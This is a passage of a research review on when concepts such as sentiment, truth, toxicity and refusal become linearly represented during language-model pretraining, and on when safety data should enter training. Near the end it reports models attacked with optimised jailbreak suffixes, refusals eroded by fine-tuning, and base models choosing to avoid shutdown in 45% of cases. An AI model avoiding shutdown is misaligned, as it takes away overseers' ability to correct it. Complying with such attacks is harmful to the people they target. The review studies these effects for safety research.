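The researchers estimate W from how small changes in s alter o, averaged over a few examples. They then score the map on faithfulness, which is how often its prediction matches the model's, and causality, which is how often it can be used in reverse to change the model's answer.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, W doubles the first and leaves the second alone, and b is (1, 0). Japan's activation (1, 2) maps to (3, 2), which gives "yen", and India's activation (2, 1) maps to (5, 1), which gives "rupee". To turn "yen" into "rupee", o has to change by (2, −1). Inverting W gives the required change in s, (1, −1). The researchers add this change to Japan's activation and run the rest of the model. The edit succeeds if the model now assigns "rupee" a higher probability than "yen". The edit can fail in a real model if the layers between s and o do something the map doesn't capture.

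The researchers rebuilt the training batches of the first-generation OLMo models, which have 1 and 7 billion weights, so they could count terms in only the text that each checkpoint had already processed. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms and counted a co-occurrence whenever two terms appeared in the same training sequence. The sequence doesn't have to state the fact that connects them, since "Japan" and "yen" may be hundreds of words apart. Exact batches weren't available for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, so the researchers used counts from the whole dataset and tested only the final model.

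The table shows how often a relation's subjects and objects had to co-occur, on average, before mean causality exceeded 0.9.

| Model | Average co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 1,097 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 4,447 |

In the OLMo models, relations above the threshold had high causality at early and late checkpoints alike. This suggests that the number of exposures matters more than how long the model has trained. It also gives a prediction for when a relation becomes linear:

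tokens at onset = threshold ÷ co-occurrences per token

In the larger OLMo, a relation whose pairs co-occur 50 times per billion tokens should become linearly represented after about 40 billion tokens of training, and one whose pairs co-occur 5 times per billion after about 400 billion.

Causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object co-occurred (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurred. Co-occurrence therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in causality (0.82² = 0.67), while either frequency alone accounts for less than half.

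These are correlations across relations that differ in more than frequency. Countries and currencies are both common and simple, so an apparent effect of frequency may be an effect of simplicity. The thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they don't show how many exposures a single fact needs. The earliest checkpoint is at 41 billion tokens, and by then models had already formed the sentiment, moral and character-trait directions described in earlier sections.

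A model can also recall rare facts without a strong linear map. Given five examples, the larger OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The causality of its linear map for this relation was only 44%. Low frequency may therefore delay the linear representation of some facts more than it delays learning them, in which case a linear probe would detect a rare concept only some time after the model had learned it.

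### Estimating frequency from a model

If frequency affects the maps, the quality of a map should help predict how often the model encountered a fact. The researchers trained a random forest regression with 100 decision trees to estimate frequency from faithfulness, causality and the probability the model gave to the right answer. They tested the regression on relations it had not been trained on.

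The regression that included the map scores estimated how often an object occurred to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more often than one that used only the model's answers. Its typical error was a factor of about 8, compared with 67 without the map scores. When fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, it was still within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average.

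The regression was barely better than guessing the average at predicting how often a subject and object co-occurred. Co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality, but that correlation compares averages for whole relations, while the regression estimates single facts, whose co-occurrence counts cluster tightly around the mean. The estimates for single facts can also be erratic. Princess Diana's true count was 27,094, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's.

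### What happens when researchers change the frequency

Common concepts may also be simple ones, and experiments that change the data avoid this problem. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with the Pythia design. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and the wording varied each time. They tested whether the models could complete these facts.

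A model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of its data or less, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. More training did not make up for a low share. Even after the model had processed each biography about 3,000 times, its accuracy at a 20% share was still close to zero, whereas at 40% it was learning them after about 400 exposures each.

A fixed number of exposures can't explain this. Gu and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity uses it where it reduces the loss most, so the model doesn't learn the biographies until they would reduce the loss more than the web text they would displace. This is closer to use frequency than to a word count, because it depends on how much the biographies reduce the loss relative to everything else in the data. The minimum share falls as models get larger, which fits the finding that the smaller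 OLMo needed more than twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one.

Capacity is probably less of an obstacle for sentiment or harm than for hundreds of thousands of random biographies, because the biographies take a lot of room to store, while a single distinction between positive and negative can help with many different texts. But Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to memorised facts.

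The closest experiment on a safety concept is about toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an unmoderated forum. They trained two models with different seeds for each proportion of 4chan data, from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The total training text ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

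They then trained a probe on every attention head to classify 8,960 statements as toxic or benign. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18) in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none. The difference was clearer among the most accurate heads. Some of this difference may come from training on an extra 5.6 billion tokens, regardless of their content. Adding the same amount of polite forum text to the other model's training data would have controlled for this.

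The effect of steering changed much more. This table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text, after steering away from toxicity. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means worse predictions of ordinary text.

| Steering | No 4chan: toxicity | Loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
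| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, but it cut toxicity by 33 points in the model trained on 4chan text and by only 5 in the model trained without it. Adding 4chan text beyond 10% of the data made steering less effective again. The benefit of 4chan text also depends on the method used to reduce toxicity. After preference optimisation, toxicity was 27.5 with 10% 4chan text and 38.9 with none, but after supervised fine-tuning the scores were 37.6 and 39.3.

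Li and colleagues suggest that a rare concept has to share its direction with others. They tested this with a tiny transformer that had only four dimensions to represent 12 sequences. For each sequence, they measured the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other sequence's direction. The more common a sequence was in the training data, the smaller this overlap was. Overlap makes steering less precise. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, moving an activation by 1 along one also moves it by 0.8 along the other.

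The experiment is good evidence that the amount of toxic text affects how well a model represents toxicity and how easily the model can be steered. Li and colleagues tested only finished models, so the experiment can't show whether more toxic text makes the toxicity direction appear sooner.

### A concept can form without the obvious pairs

A low co-occurrence count doesn't always mean that the data contain little evidence about a concept. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics of English Wikipedia and computed word vectors from the rest. The vectors for the months still formed a circle in calendar order.

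The words that occur near a month's name reflect its season. Suppose "December" occurs 8 times near "ski" and once near "beach", "January" 7 times near "ski" and twice near "beach", and "August" once near "ski" and 9 times near "beach". The dot product of the counts is 8 × 7 + 1 × 2 = 58 for December and January, but 8 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 17 for December and August. December and January therefore get similar vectors even if no sentence mentions both.

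Karkada and colleagues removed the pairs only from word-vector models, which learn from co-occurrence alone, but they found similar shapes in language models trained on ordinary text. If the same holds for sentiment, thousands of words would contribute to its representation, and counting only "good" and "bad" would greatly underestimate the evidence in the data.

### Counting a concept's name

The largest test of whether frequency explains onset comes from Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They studied 1,270 concepts used to judge writing, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and measured how well one model could convey each concept to another. They also counted how often the words in each concept's name occur in Dolma, an open training dataset. This frequency had essentially no relationship with onset (correlation 0.033, 95% confidence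 interval −0.022 to 0.088). "Active voice", for example, has a very common name and a late onset.

This is strong evidence against name counts as an explanation, but weaker evidence against frequency in general. Onset here means the capability level at which a concept is conveyed, estimated from 14 finished models of different sizes, not a point in training. Dolma stands in for training data that the developers have not released. Spangher and colleagues also acknowledge that the count is a coarse proxy because names are made of ordinary words.

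The names may also be too common for the test to detect an effect. Their words occur about a million times on average, hundreds of times the co-occurrence thresholds for factual relations. If frequency matters only up to some point, all of these concepts could be far past it. The same may be true of simple sentiment words. A word that makes up one token in 100,000 would have occurred 42,000 times by the time the sentiment probe passed its threshold in OLMo 2, at 4.2 billion tokens.

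Word frequency has a large influence on what models predict. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) studied 1,314 checkpoints of three types of model, along with existing models, and found that word frequency, the frequency of short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. But predicting a word differs from representing a concept. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that frequency affects the vectors for words throughout training, but could not separate its effect from those of some other properties of words.

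### Truth, harm and refusal

Truth tests often use facts that pair a subject with an object, though truth itself is not such a pair. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo checkpoints more often recalled facts that were frequent in the data, and that this link appeared early and grew stronger. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the number of mentions of a person or place under any name predicted accuracy better than the number of mentions under the particular name used in the question. Frequency counts for a truth dataset should therefore include every name for the same thing.

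The direction of a statement also matters. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), models recognised a fact more readily when its subject was common and its object rare than when it was stated the other way round. A truth probe's score could therefore rise at different times for two versions of the same fact.

The evidence above concerns facts rather than the truth direction. No particular words mark that direction, so its frequency has to be measured by how often recognising that something is false helps a model. In the toy model of truth described earlier, the direction appeared later when false examples were rarer, as expected if its timing depends on how often it is useful. Nobody appears to have measured this frequency in real text.

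Harmful text is easier to count because classifiers can find it, but the toxicity experiment included measurements only from the end of training. Researchers have not counted the AI-written refusals in the training data of newer base models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues proposed prevalence as an explanation for character traits but did not measure it.

| Evidence | How frequency was established | Compared with | Does it support frequency? |
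|---|---|---|---|
| Factual relations (*The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*) | co-occurrences counted up to each checkpoint | linear maps at each checkpoint | yes |
| Biographies (Gu and colleagues) | set by experiment | recall | yes, but the share matters as well as the count |
| Toxicity (Li and colleagues) | set by experiment | probes and steering in finished models | yes for quality, untested for timing |
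| Months (Karkada and colleagues) | co-occurrences removed | geometry of word vectors | not if only direct pairs count |
| Writing concepts (Spangher and colleagues) | name words counted in a substitute dataset | onset across model sizes | no |
| Character traits in OLMo 3 | assumed | first persona vectors | untested |
| Refusal in base models | inferred from the date of the data | refusal rates | untested |

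### The count that would test the order

A direct test would estimate how often the model uses each of several concepts and compare this with when each became linearly represented in the same training run. To estimate use of a concept, researchers could remove its direction from the finished model, run the model on a random sample of the training text, and record the tokens where the loss rises clearly more than it does after removing a random direction.

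Suppose a finished model uses the concept of sentiment at 4,000 of every million tokens and refusal at 20, a 200-fold difference. If every concept needs the same number of uses to become linearly represented, and sentiment gets there after 4.2 billion training tokens, refusal should get there after 840 billion. If refusal became linearly represented much earlier, that would count against this rule. The estimate would be rough, since the finished model may use a concept differently from an early checkpoint, and one direction may represent several concepts.

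The test would need more concepts than the four in the OLMo 2 run, because four could fall into the predicted order by chance. Seven concepts would do so only once in 5,040 tries. The probes' test examples should also have similar lexical floors, which they did not in the OLMo 2 run.

An experiment that changes the data would be even more convincing. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 GPUs, so repeating them with frequent checkpoints would be feasible. Researchers could replace some of the toxic posts with harmless posts from a similar forum to keep the total amount of text the same. If learning time is proportional to 1/frequency, doubling the share of toxic text should halve the number of tokens before toxicity becomes readable.

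## What besides frequency could set the order?

Two concepts that are equally common in the training data can still become linearly represented at different times. One may predict the surrounding text more reliably, depend on fewer words, or build on something the model has already learned. Small networks show each of these effects, but no published study appears to have tested them against one another on safety-relevant concepts. There is also a theory of why training produces linear representations, but it hardly predicts when they appear.

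### Stronger patterns first

The best-understood explanation comes from deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. They are too simple to learn language, but we can calculate exactly how they learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the training data into patterns, each linking a group of inputs to a group of outputs. A pattern's strength, s, measures how closely the two go together. (Formally, it is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs.)

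Let a be the strength that a two-layer network has learned so far. It is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. Each weight grows in proportion to the other and to the remaining error, s − a. If the two weights are equal, this gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The time to go from a starting value a₀ to a later value a₁ is then

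t = (τ/2s) ln[a₁(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a₁))]

At the halfway point, a₁ and s − a₁ both equal s/2 and cancel:

t½ = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 2 takes (τ/4) ln 1,999 = 1.9τ to reach half its full strength, and one of strength 0.5 takes τ ln 499 = 6.2τ. When the stronger pattern is halfway, the weaker one has reached only 1.3% of its full strength. The two therefore seem to appear one after the other, although the network trains on both throughout. In a single-layer network, patterns of every strength get halfway at about 0.69τ, so the order depends on having several layers as well as on the data.

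This also explains why broad distinctions come before fine ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own, such as flying. The strengths and times are then:

| Pattern | Strength | Halfway at |
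|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.5τ |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 2.2τ |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 3.5τ |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 3.5τ |

The animal–plant distinction is stronger because all four items and six of the seven properties contribute to it, whereas only two items and two properties separate the canary from the salmon. Once the network has learned to separate animals from plants, but not yet the canary from the salmon, it can make errors that nothing in the data supports. For a while, it increasingly predicts that salmon fly.

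Strength combines frequency with consistency. For a single cue and outcome, it is roughly the cue's frequency multiplied by how much the cue changes the chance of the outcome. A cue that occurs 1,000 times per million tokens and raises that chance by 20 percentage points is about as strong as one that occurs 250 times per million and raises it by 80 points.

For categories hidden among unrelated items, Saxe and colleagues derive a similar quantity, which they call coherence:

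coherence = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

A category contains K_o of the N_o items and K_f of the N_f features. Each item in the category has each of the category's features with probability p, and all other item–feature pairs occur with probability q. The network never learns a category whose coherence is 1 or less. With q at 0.1, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the factor of coherence that depends on p and q from 7.1 to 1.8, so the category would have to cover four times as many item–feature pairs to keep the same coherence.

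This could explain why lying might become linearly represented late even if lies are common, because most lies look like ordinary statements. But nobody appears to have measured the strength of lying, or of any other safety concept, in real text.

### Does the formula hold for language models?

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, applied the same mathematics to predicting the next word. The patterns come from a table of which words ever follow which contexts, and the time to learn a pattern is again inversely proportional to its strength. As expected, a two-layer transformer trained on sentences about organisms separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

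The proof assumes squared-error loss, which language models don't normally use, and treats each context's vector as a free parameter instead of the output of a transformer. Single patterns also often had no clear meaning, which is a bigger problem for studies of concepts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine five to seven patterns to get groups such as past-tense verbs. So even if a model learns the strongest patterns first, those patterns may not be concepts that anyone would probe for.

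Fully trained models show the ranking that the theory requires. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that the strongest components of word vectors separate broad branches of a taxonomy, and weaker ones separate finer branches. They found the same arrangement in the output vectors of Gemma 2B but didn't test when it forms during training.

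There are several reasons to expect a transformer to deviate from the formula. The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and small initial weights, aligned so that each pattern passes from layer to layer without mixing with the others. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) looked for this alignment in Pythia and found it only for the strongest component. Saxe and colleagues expected the formula's fit to nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

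The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also affects the order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser that developers have begun to use for language models. In a linear network, simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weaker ones first, which reverses the order calculated above. For example, a pattern of strength 0.5 takes half as long to learn as one of strength 2.

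Chance may also have a larger role in attention layers. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) show in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that linear networks learn in stages because patterns differ in strength, whereas a simplified form of attention does so because some heads happen to start with larger weights. This is a reason to expect timing to vary between random seeds even with the same data.

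### Simpler patterns first

Simplicity can mean several things, and the meaning with the best evidence is the number of tokens a pattern involves. Networks first learn how common single tokens are, then which tokens follow which, and later the longer-range structure. Researchers call this distributional simplicity bias.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested whether Pythia learns simple statistics before complex ones, using artificial text. In one kind of text, each token was drawn at random according to its frequency in the Pile. In another, each token was drawn according to how often it follows the previous token. Pythia's loss on such text should fall while the model learns the matching statistic and rise once it learns structure that the text lacks. For example, suppose a model learns that "York" follows "New" half the time. It then has to halve the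 probability of every other word after "New", which adds one bit to its loss whenever text of the first kind continues with a different word. The measured curves have this U shape, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models develop during training.

Late checkpoints are harder to interpret because the model begins to adapt to the artificial text as it processes more of it. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia adapted to the second kind of text only after training step 8,000, or 17 billion tokens.

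Newer work supports the early part of the sequence. *Position* describes Chang and Bergen's 2025 finding that, early in training, language models form a subnetwork that predicts the next token from the current one.

If the same simplicity bias applies to concepts, concepts that a probe can read from single words should appear before those that depend on combinations of words. In OLMo 2, moral words did appear before moral meaning in context. But this is weak evidence for a simplicity bias, because a combination of words can never occur more often than the words in it. *Position* raises the same doubt about the whole literature, since the bias may be towards frequent patterns, and simple patterns may just happen to be frequent.

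Artificial tasks can separate the effects of frequency and difficulty. The odd-or-even tasks in the previous section were equally hard and differed only in frequency. Other experiments vary the difficulty by changing k, the number of digits (out of n) that count towards the sum. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews evidence that the number of training steps grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k. If the power were exactly k and there were 20 digits, a task with three relevant digits would take 20 times as many steps as an equally frequent task with two. Difficulty can therefore delay learning on its own, at least on these tasks.

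It is harder to say in advance which of two natural concepts is simpler. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that the training data determine whether a model's simplicity bias favours a rule based on word order or one based on sentence structure. Zhang and colleagues offer a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on timing, the number of neurons or attention heads a network needs to express a solution. Without such a measure, we could call any concept simple after the fact because it appeared early. Nobody appears to have counted the neurons or heads needed for truth, lying or refusal.

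### Concepts that need other concepts

A model may also be unable to learn one concept until it has learned another. The theory of "leap complexity" estimates how much an intermediate step can speed up learning. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each +1 or −1, and the target is x₁x₂x₃. No single input or pair is correlated with the target, so the network has to find all three inputs at once. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, it can find x₁ first and then add one input at a time. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* conjectures, and proves in a restricted setting, that with d inputs the learning time grows as d to the power of the largest leap (the most new inputs the network must find at once), or as d² if that is larger. Ignoring constants, the first target would take 100³ = 1,000,000 steps and the second 100² = 10,000.

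The largest test on language models is the study of 91 tasks described earlier. Liu and colleagues built 38 of those tasks by chaining simpler ones. In one, the model must turn "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3, so the parts can't all be strict prerequisites as measured.

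The 54 cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a model does each of two steps correctly 85% of the time, independently. It passes an 80% threshold on both steps but gets the combination right only 72% of the time. The combined task would then reach the threshold later than its steps, even if learning one step never helped with another. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so some of the 54 may be ties.

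Interfering with training gives better evidence. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) trained small transformers to continue repeated sequences and, during training, suppressed the components that contributed most to their predictions. Accuracy on new sequences fell. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that models trained to fill in missing words cannot handle grammar without attention heads that follow grammatical relations.

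For the concepts in this report, a plausible set of dependencies is:

- facts → truth → lying
- facts → lying
- word valence → refusal

| Arrow | Why the first might be needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts → truth | Rejecting "Lyon is in Spain" requires knowing where Lyon is | The toy model memorised facts first; in Pythia the two improved almost together |
| Truth → lying | A model could recognise lies partly as false statements | In base models, truth probes partly detect sycophantic lies; order untested |
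| Facts → lying | A model's false answer is a lie only if it has the right one | Follows from the definition |
| Word valence → refusal | Unpleasant words are an easy cue to harmful requests | Harm directions affect finished assistants; order untested |

To test properly whether one concept depends on another, researchers would have to keep the first from forming and see whether the second is delayed. No published study appears to have done this for any of the four arrows. The arrow to refusal is the most doubtful, because a model can learn to write refusals by imitation before it represents harm well.

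### Why directions form at all

The remaining explanation concerns the form of a representation. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) treats text as the product of hidden yes-or-no concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" implies that the next word is royal but doesn't specify its gender, so it could be "king" or "queen".

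Because a word's score is the dot product of a context vector f and the word's own vector g, the log of the odds between the two words is

f · (g_king − g_queen)

If the male word is twice as likely as the female one whenever the context leaves gender open, this dot product must be ln 2, or about 0.69, in every such context. The same holds for f · (g_man − g_woman). Two differences that have the same dot product with many varied context vectors must be the same, apart from any component orthogonal to all of those vectors. The model therefore ends up with a single gender direction, even though nobody designed it to have one.

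Real text rarely has such regular odds, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument, about gradient descent. When the context does settle the gender, training has to push the probability of the wrong word towards zero, which moves every male–female difference in the same direction. Suppose two differences start perpendicular, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). After each has moved by (1, 1), their cosine is 0.8, and after each has moved by a total of (10, 10), it is 0.995.

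Under the theorem, the cosine approaches 1 if training continues forever with the context vectors held fixed. The theorem doesn't predict when concepts start to become linearly represented, or in what order. It also applies to the vectors for output words, while most of the probes in this report use the middle layers.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate the time course in a linear network that learns about shape and colour. They measure the cosine between the direction for shape among red objects and the direction for shape among blue ones, which is 1 when a single direction works for both colours. The learning time is inversely proportional to the strength of shape in the inputs times its strength in the targets, so strength again sets the timing, and the linear form adds no separate delay.

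In their solution, the cosine can also rise above its final value during training. If the network starts with small weights, it learns shape first and the directions line up almost perfectly. Later it learns how shape and colour interact, and the directions partly separate. A concept could therefore look most linear in the middle of training.

The cosine affects the results of transfer tests like the one on moral context. Yang and colleagues show that the error on the new kind of example is about Φ(−kα), where α is the cosine, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k measures how well separated the classes are. With k = 2, the error is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. So the model may have all the information about a concept well before a transfer test can detect it.

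### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In natural text, the explanations usually predict the same order, but not always. For example, "not good" is far more common than "perfidious", so strength predicts that a model learns the valence of "not good" first. Simplicity predicts the reverse, because the valence of "perfidious" depends on only one word. Prerequisites imply that "not good" comes after "good", but don't predict whether it comes before "perfidious".

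Real words make a poor test, since a model could guess the valence of a rare word from its fragments. Researchers could instead add short passages with invented words to ordinary pretraining text. Each passage would end in one of two invented words, and two rules would occur equally often:

- **Single-word rule:** one word in the passage makes the first ending 60% likely, and another makes it 40% likely.
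- **Matching rule:** the passage names two of 20 invented animals, which belong to two groups. The first ending is 95% likely if the animals are from the same group and 5% likely if they are not.

Some training runs would also include passages stating each animal's group. The others would replace these with passages of the same length about an irrelevant grouping.

| Explanation | Which rule comes first? | Effect of removing the group passages |
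|---|---|---|
| Strength | matching | little |
| Simplicity | single-word | little |
| Prerequisites | no prediction | the matching rule is delayed |
| Pressure towards linear form | no prediction | no prediction |

The prediction based on strength holds only if we measure strength over pairs of animals. Each animal on its own occurs equally often with each ending, so a network that processes the animals separately and only adds up the evidence could never learn the matching rule.

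Researchers could then raise the single-word rule's reliability gradually from 60% to 95% and find where the order switches. That would measure how much extra strength makes up for having to combine two words. At each checkpoint they should fit a linear probe and a small neural network, with some pairs of animals held out. If the neural network succeeded earlier, the gap would show how long the concept took to become linear.

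*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers seldom change training data at realistic scale because of the cost, but a first version of the experiment could use small models. This would make it practical to use several random seeds and to add a second set of runs with Muon, where the stronger rule might no longer come first.

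## What does the order imply for intervening during training?

Suppose a developer wants to influence how a model represents harm, honesty or its own character. The early onsets in the previous sections suggest acting early, and the argument for doing so rests on three premises:

- The relevant directions form early in pretraining.
- Text or steering that shapes them at that stage has a lasting effect.
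- The same change costs more later, or holds less well.

Some directions form early, but the evidence only partly supports the other two premises. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model works much better during pretraining than afterward. For good behaviour, though, adding a little text at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding ten times as much over the whole run.

### Which directions form early?

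In the OLMo models, moral words, simple sentiment and three character traits passed their thresholds for detection within about 13 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of pretraining. The truth of a statement takes longer to become readable and keeps getting clearer until the end of pretraining. Nobody has measured when a representation of lying forms, and the direction that controls an assistant's refusals forms mostly in post-training. Intervening early in pretraining could therefore act on the moral and character directions as they form, but little of the refusal direction would exist yet.

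A direction that forms early can still change a great deal. OLMo 3's first persona vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so later training could undo most of what a developer did to them at that point. Developers also have little need to hurry, because more than 99% of pretraining remains when those vectors first appear.

### Can early text shape a direction?

The fine-tuning test that Reblitz-Richardson used to compare fragility is also a small test of intervening during training. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of OLMo 2's step-1,000 checkpoint for another 1,000 steps each. At that checkpoint, the moral-word probe was still improving. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. A layer counted as fragile if noise within the tested range pushed its probe below 60% accuracy.

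| Training text | Tokens | Loss, start to end | Peak probe accuracy | Fragile layers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 247,000 | 4.3 to 4.0 | 74% | 6 |
| Bare moral statements | 500,000 | 5.5 to 1.0 | 75% | 10 |
| Darwin | 420,000 | 5.0 to 4.4 | 75% | 7 |

The probes were about equally accurate, but the two copies trained on natural text tolerated 42% and 60% more noise than the copy trained on bare statements. Correcting for the scale of the activations reduced these margins to 28% and 36% (critical noise of 1.75 and 1.87, compared with 1.37 for bare statements).

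This is weak support for teaching morality early. Moral stories had no clear advantage over Darwin, so the moral content may not have mattered. The low final loss on the bare statements shows that the model had memorised their templates, so repeated statements about cookery might have done the same damage. The test also used only one starting checkpoint and no further pretraining afterwards, so it can't show whether the text would have had less effect later or whether the effect would have lasted.

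### When should safety data start?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of timing. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data came from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). It consists of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the risks, plus refusal dialogues and moral lessons based on the worst pages.

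One version of the training also inserted a special tag at random points in harmful text. The tag makes it possible to generate text with a method called SafeBeam, which develops several continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half where the tag is most likely to come next.

The safety data started at 0, 20 or 60% of pretraining (0, 120 or 360 billion tokens). Until then, the model trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout and never got the safety data.

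Sam and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests at three stages: after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The mathematics is harmless, but this kind of fine-tuning often erodes refusals. They also attacked the models with suffixes optimised to make them comply.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
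|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20 or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimised suffixes | no clear difference | 20 or 60% |

The mathematics result with ordinary sampling is less certain than the table suggests. Sam and colleagues favour starting at about 20% in their text but at 0 or 20% in a figure caption, so any advantage over starting immediately is probably small. Training on safe text alone produced the least safe base model.

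Introducing safety data early did not make the models less capable. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when the data started at 0% of training, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with no safety data. Much of the difference came from a trivia test, where the scores were 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8%, and 6.0%, respectively. The rewritten pages may have restored facts that the safe-only text lacked. Earlier starts also made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

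Sam and colleagues then trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text. In the last layer, the separation was clearest when the safety data started at 0%, and this effect was much larger with the tags. The first and middle layers showed similar trends. This fits the SafeBeam results, because SafeBeam relies on the model associating the tag with harmful text. But the models with the clearest separation were not the safest under ordinary sampling, so clearer separation does not guarantee safer behaviour.

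There are three reasons not to conclude from these results that safety data should wait until 20%. The first is that the models saw different amounts of it. Safety data was in the mix for 600 billion tokens of training in one model, 480 billion in another and 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, and infer that timing matters too. But a moderate amount might be best whatever the timing, as it was for 4chan text in the toxicity experiment described earlier. Keeping the amount fixed and varying only when the data appears would separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

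Second, no model began with ordinary web text. The models that got safety data late had filtered data from the start, so the experiment compares two early safety measures and can't show what happens when a developer takes no safety measures for the first 120 billion tokens. Finally, the safety data always continued to the end of pretraining once it started. Testing whether early shaping lasts would require a model whose safety data stopped early.

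### Do the effects last?

Pretraining can leave effects that instruction tuning hides. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests after safety training. After the models were fine-tuned on mathematics, the one with ordinary pretraining complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained with the full set of safety measures complied with 8.4%.

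Maini and colleagues also compared tags added during pretraining with tags added only at instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, the model with early tags complied with about 8% of harmful requests and the model with late tags with about 30%. This gap may not be due to timing alone, because the models seem to differ in other ways. The 8% matches the result for the full set of measures, while the model with late tags had standard pretraining. With the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons but no tags, the rate was already down to 20%. The late tags also appeared in far less text.

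Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a different result in *Alignment Pretraining*, which studied how models expect AI systems to behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without invented documents about AI systems in difficult situations. They then asked each model to choose between two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The base model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the text throughout training, the rate was 9%.

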